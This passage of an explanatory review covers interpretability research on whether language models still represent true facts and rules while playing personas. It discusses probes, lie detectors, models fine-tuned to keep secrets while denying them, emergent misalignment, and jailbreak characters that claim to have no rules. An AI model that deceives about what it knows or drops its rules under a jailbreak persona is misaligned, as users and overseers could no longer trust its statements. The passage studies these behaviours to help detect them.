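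Developers can also try to remove a fact after training, which is called unlearning. They usually check whether the model still answers questions about the fact, but a model that answers wrongly may still have the fact in its weights and fail to retrieve it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and asked about the rest. Accuracy on the rest returned to about 88% of its original level. The models could not have inferred these facts from the retraining, so most of these facts must still have been in the weights.

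## Does the network still represent facts and rules that a character denies?

When a character says she has never heard of Peru's capital, the network may have represented "Lima" internally and written something else, or it may have produced the denial without representing "Lima" at all. Researchers use probes, which read the network's internal activity, to tell these cases apart.

For every token, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe, the simplest and most common kind, gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

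s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers from the network, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers run the network on statements they know to be true or false, and adjust w and b until the true ones score high and the false ones score low. One can picture w as a direction, with the probe measuring how far h lies along it.

Researchers test a probe across personas by training it on a character who answers truthfully and then applying it, unchanged, to one who doesn't. If its scores still match the truth, the network distinguishes true from false even while writing the second character's wrong answers. If the scores match that character's answers instead, the probe had only learned to predict what the network was about to write.

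Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and one that ranks every false item above every true one gets 0.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. Bob placed every city east of Greenwich in the northern hemisphere, so he would place Sydney there. When checking sums, he accepted a total only if its first digit was one higher than in the correct answer, so he would reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78.

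The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using questions on which the two disagreed. They expressed the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is roughly how well Bob's answers track the truth, and the ceiling is how well Alice's do. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered about 75% of the gap.

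That probe read the network's activity after the researchers had supplied both possible answers. A simpler probe, which read the activity before any answer appeared, still recovered 81% in the first test. The network therefore represented something close to the right answer before it gave Bob's wrong one.

Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. This is what one would expect if the network computes the truth first and Bob's answer afterwards, though probes cannot confirm that order.

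Before the experiment, Mallen and colleagues considered several ways a network might represent its characters' knowledge. Each character's knowledge might be active only when that character is present, which would be the closest equivalent of separate memories. Every character's knowledge might be active all the time. The network might also always represent the truth, or some typical character's view of it, and adjust the output to suit whoever is speaking. The results are strong evidence against the first possibility, at least for these models, but don't clearly decide between the other two. When the researchers applied probes trained on Bob's answers to Alice's prompts, the probes did not simply switch to her answers, so some trace of what Bob would say may have been present there too.

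Bob is hardly a character, though, because the name is a single word that triggers wrong answers, without any beliefs about the world that would explain them.

### Characters with a worldview

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They wrote false statements that people of the period believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and, for comparison, false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

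Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on 300 examples of a character's speech made it answer questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. Yet it raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the period accepted scored 0.86. (The false beliefs must have started at nearly 0.4, so the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds.)

The model's behaviour was consistent with this. The researchers wrote one of the false beliefs as the character's own statement and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The character stood by it only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. It often backed down while staying in the role. Statements that the character went on to defend also tended to have higher probe scores, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

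More thorough training had a larger effect. In one method, the researchers wrote a short description of the character's outlook, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted it, and then trained it further on the character's reflections about itself. The character then defended the period's false beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern facts far more often than the untrained model. The researchers also report a shift of 0.124 in the probe scores, but they use the same number elsewhere for the difference between two kinds of false statement, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

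The largest shift came from models not trained to play a character. The researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. False statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale, and the models defended 56% of the false statements tested. These statements differed from the ones used with Darwin, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's prompt or manner of speaking is a poor guide to how far training has changed what the network treats as true.

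The study leaves open whether light role-play training shifts the network's representation of truth slightly or not at all. In one analysis, the period's false beliefs held up better than other false statements for all 15 characters. In another, which used a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model, this difference disappeared. Neither result suggests that the character's beliefs replace the modern facts.

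### What is the probe reading?

In the main analysis by Sturgeon and colleagues, the false statements came in the user's message, so the probe read the network's response to someone else's claim. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had the characters write the false statements themselves. They asked each of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, about 100 questions that the persona would answer by contradicting established facts. They kept only questions that each model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

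Most older probes seemed to do well at separating the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. But each true answer followed an assistant prompt and each false answer followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the character prompt. In this version, the flat-earther says in one copy that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. These are AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B:

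| How the researchers trained the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes scored below chance when the prompts were the same, meaning they tended to rate the character's false answers as more truthful than the true ones. The formatting test suggests why. The researchers asked for a simple sum in square brackets, then supplied the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The first three probes usually gave the wrong answer the higher score. They had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which normally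 goes together with being true.

To break that link, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. The resulting probe, in the last row, passed the formatting test, as they had designed it to. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive because none of them appeared in its training data. On two other models, its score never fell below 0.900.

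This is the best evidence that the network still distinguishes true from false in a character's speech. It also explains how earlier work could have reached the opposite conclusion. Someone using only the "Did you lie?" probe might have concluded that the network adopts the flat-earther's beliefs, when the probe was measuring something else.

But the probe read the network's activity after the network had processed the whole answer. It worked like a recognition test, in which the network responds differently to "the Earth is round" than to "the Earth is flat". That doesn't show that knowledge of the Earth's shape had any effect while the network was composing the flat-earther's reply.

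The researchers also warn that they may have missed other misleading cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 on the characters, for a reason nobody has identified.

### When the truth reading reverses

Longer conversations provide the strongest evidence against a fixed internal record of truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a game in which a user tells the model it is "opposite day". After a couple of examples, a probe that had separated true from false answers scored the false ones higher. As with the formatting test, the probe might only have been tracking which answer was expected, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples until it correctly distinguished true from false answers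 both in the game and outside it.

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still scored true answers higher on general science questions, but it scored false answers higher on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers also changed, from 77.8% correct on the chakra questions before the conversation to none correct after it.

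Whether a language model has conscious experiences is disputed, so it is hard to say that a reversal on that topic is a change from true to false. The chakra result avoids this problem but comes from a single conversation.

A network can still hold the information when a probe's reading reverses. If every false answer scored above every true one, the probe would still separate them perfectly, and anyone who knew about the reversal could swap the labels. The reversals were also easy to undo. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. When the chakra conversation ended with the model criticising its earlier replies, the reading moved partway back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the network reorganises its activity to suit the role it is playing, and that its knowledge does not fundamentally change. This seems right, because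 facts lost from the network could not return a turn later.

The finding does undermine the idea that one direction in the network's activity means "true" in every conversation. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis by Ying and colleagues that could fit this finding. They argue that a network has a range of directions for truth, some general and others specific to a subject.

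It is less clear why von Klinski and colleagues found a stable reading and Lampinen and colleagues didn't. Both tested Gemma 3 27B and trained their probes on deliberately wrong answers as well as ordinary ones. But von Klinski's characters answered one question after a short prompt, whereas in Lampinen's study Gemma appeared to have been making claims about chakras for several turns. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes when the conversation contained a science fiction story instead, so the model's apparent role in the conversation seems to matter more than the topic. The studies also probed different tokens and used different questions. Running both probes on both sets of material would show which difference is responsible.

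Until someone does that, the stable reading holds for brief role-play about well-established facts, but it may not hold when a user talks to a character for an afternoon.

### Models trained to keep a secret

The characters discussed so far contradicted facts that the model would normally state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they have it, which is closer to a character who denies knowing something.

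One model learned to give advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while saying that it had no information about the user's gender. Its training examples never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the advice in them. A second model hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. A third followed encoded instructions without revealing what they were.

A smaller model then tried to guess each secret from an exchange with the secret-keeping model. In most cases, it did better when it also received words or descriptions derived from the secret-keeping model's internal activity. A control makes this result much more convincing. The same readings, taken from the network before it was trained on the secrets, didn't help, except with the encoded instructions, which the original network could already partly decode.

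The readings were less useful when somebody asked about the secret directly, and for the word-guessing model they were almost useless. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* explains that a model can refuse such a question without calling up the answer. It has learned a response to questions about its secret that is the same whether the word is "gold" or "moon".

In some denials, the network may therefore never start to retrieve the fact, so the denial is neither a lie nor a failed retrieval. If a probe finds no trace of a fact while a character is denying it, the weights may still hold the fact, and it may well appear when the next question depends on it.

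Artificial secrets can also be too easy to find. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left traces of it in activity where it would not normally appear and made the internal readings work unrealistically well. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had reported that such methods could recover the secret word from a similar model, but the later results better indicate how hard this is when the model simply refuses to answer.

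### Information that the network holds but may not use

A successful probe shows that the right answer was available in the network, but not whether Bob's answer depended on it. Bob's two rules illustrate the difference. To accept 78 as the total of 23 and 45, the network needs to compute 68, or something close to it. To put Sydney in the northern hemisphere, it needs only Sydney's longitude, which is east of Greenwich, not its latitude. The right answer therefore probably plays a part in Bob's answer to the first question but not the second. Yet the best probe did about equally well on both, recovering 92% of the gap for addition and 91% for hemispheres.

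To test that, researchers have to intervene on the activity. Mallen and colleagues used a mirror reflection along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ) · w]w

Here μ is the average activity and w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1. If the activity is three units from the average on the "true" side, the reflection moves it to three units from the average on the "false" side.

The experiment used directions from different kinds of probe. Logistic regression finds the combination of activity values that best separates true items from false ones. Another probe subtracts the average activity for false items from the average for true ones. Logistic regression was slightly better at recovering the truth from Bob's prompts (81% of the gap, against 76%), but reflecting the activity along the difference-of-averages direction changed Bob's answers far more. Logistic regression thus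 picked up something that had less effect on the output, perhaps a by-product that later layers don't use.

Interventions can also be hard to interpret. When Mallen and colleagues altered the early layers, the network's answers became roughly random whichever probe they used, probably because the change put the network in a state that never occurs normally. An answer can change because researchers removed the relevant information or because they disrupted the network more generally. To tell which happened, they need to check whether a similar change in an unrelated direction has the same effect.

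The effect of an intervention can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the model's activity in a particular direction made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. They point out that this does not test whether the truth readings in their main experiment affect answers, because they took those readings only after an answer was already in place.

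None of these studies intervened on a fact that a persona claimed never to have heard of. Researchers could do this using the product ratings that Lee and colleagues collected. They could take an open-weight model that rates psyllium husk above its invented twin and, while the persona is composing her rating, replace the activity for the real name with the activity for the invented one. If her rating fell to the twin's level, it must have depended on something the network associates with the real name. As a control, they could swap the activity for two invented names, which should make little difference. This test would still not separate knowledge of psyllium from an inference based on the word "husk". Varying which layers are replaced could help, since the spelling of a name and facts about the product may become available at different layers.

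### Characters who say they have no rules

A jailbreak character is a persona that a user sets up to claim that the model's rules do not exist or do not apply to the persona. Discussions of jailbreaks often merge three separate questions: whether the character says it has no rules, whether the model stops following its rules, and whether the network stops representing a harmful request as harmful.

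Whether a character denies having rules, whether the model follows them, and whether the network still represents them are separate questions. The character's statements answer only the first. A model can write "I have no rules" and refuse the next request, or it can comply with a harmful request without any character having denied anything. Researchers can answer the second by counting refusals, but the third requires looking at the network's activity.

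In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the goblin experiments, studied three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the activity at the end of the user's request with the activity just before the reply. At the end of the request, the activity for harmful requests that the models accepted looked like the activity for harmful requests they refused. Just before the reply, it looked like the activity for harmless requests they accepted. Harmless questions that the models refused, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, showed the opposite pattern. The models seemed to represent whether a request was harmful separately from whether they would refuse it.

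An intervention supported this. The researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which models also use to refuse. Pushing the activity in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". These different effects suggest that the two directions represent different things.

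Some jailbreaks mainly weakened the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place. Others, which relied on persuasion, sometimes weakened the harm signal too. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to classify template-based jailbreak requests that the models had not refused. This method classified all of them as harmful in the two Llama models, but only 53.5% in Qwen2. They also trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal hardly changed. So a model can stop following its rules while the network still represents the request as harmful, but the third claim is also sometimes true.

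The comparison behind these figures did not include harmless requests in the same templates. A template may look suspicious whatever request it contains, and a signal that marked every templated request as harmful would also have scored 100%. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) has a design that can address this problem for role-play. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and presented both with and without the role-play. They then grouped the harmful requests by whether the role-play reversed the model's refusal, and intervened on the network's activity. A signal that represents harm should separate the two requests in each pair when both appear in the same role.

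Probes for harmful requests also tend to work badly on data unlike the data used to develop them. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), such probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence, because their harm signal worked fairly well on innocent requests that sound dangerous, and intervening on it changed the models' judgements. But they tested small, older models on single requests. In the opposite-day conversation, a probe for ethical answers reversed, as the one for factual answers did. It is therefore uncertain whether a harm signal would persist through a long conversation with a jailbreak character.

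Even a reliable harm signal would be weak evidence about the character's original claim, which was about rules. A network can represent a request as dangerous without representing that a rule forbids it, and many rules have nothing to do with danger. For example, a company might instruct its chatbot never to discuss a competitor's products. Researchers could tell a character to insist that no such rule exists, then measure the network's activity and how readily the character discusses those products, and compare both with the results when the rule is missing from the prompt. This would safely test whether a denied rule still has an effect, using a control condition in which the network has never seen the rule.
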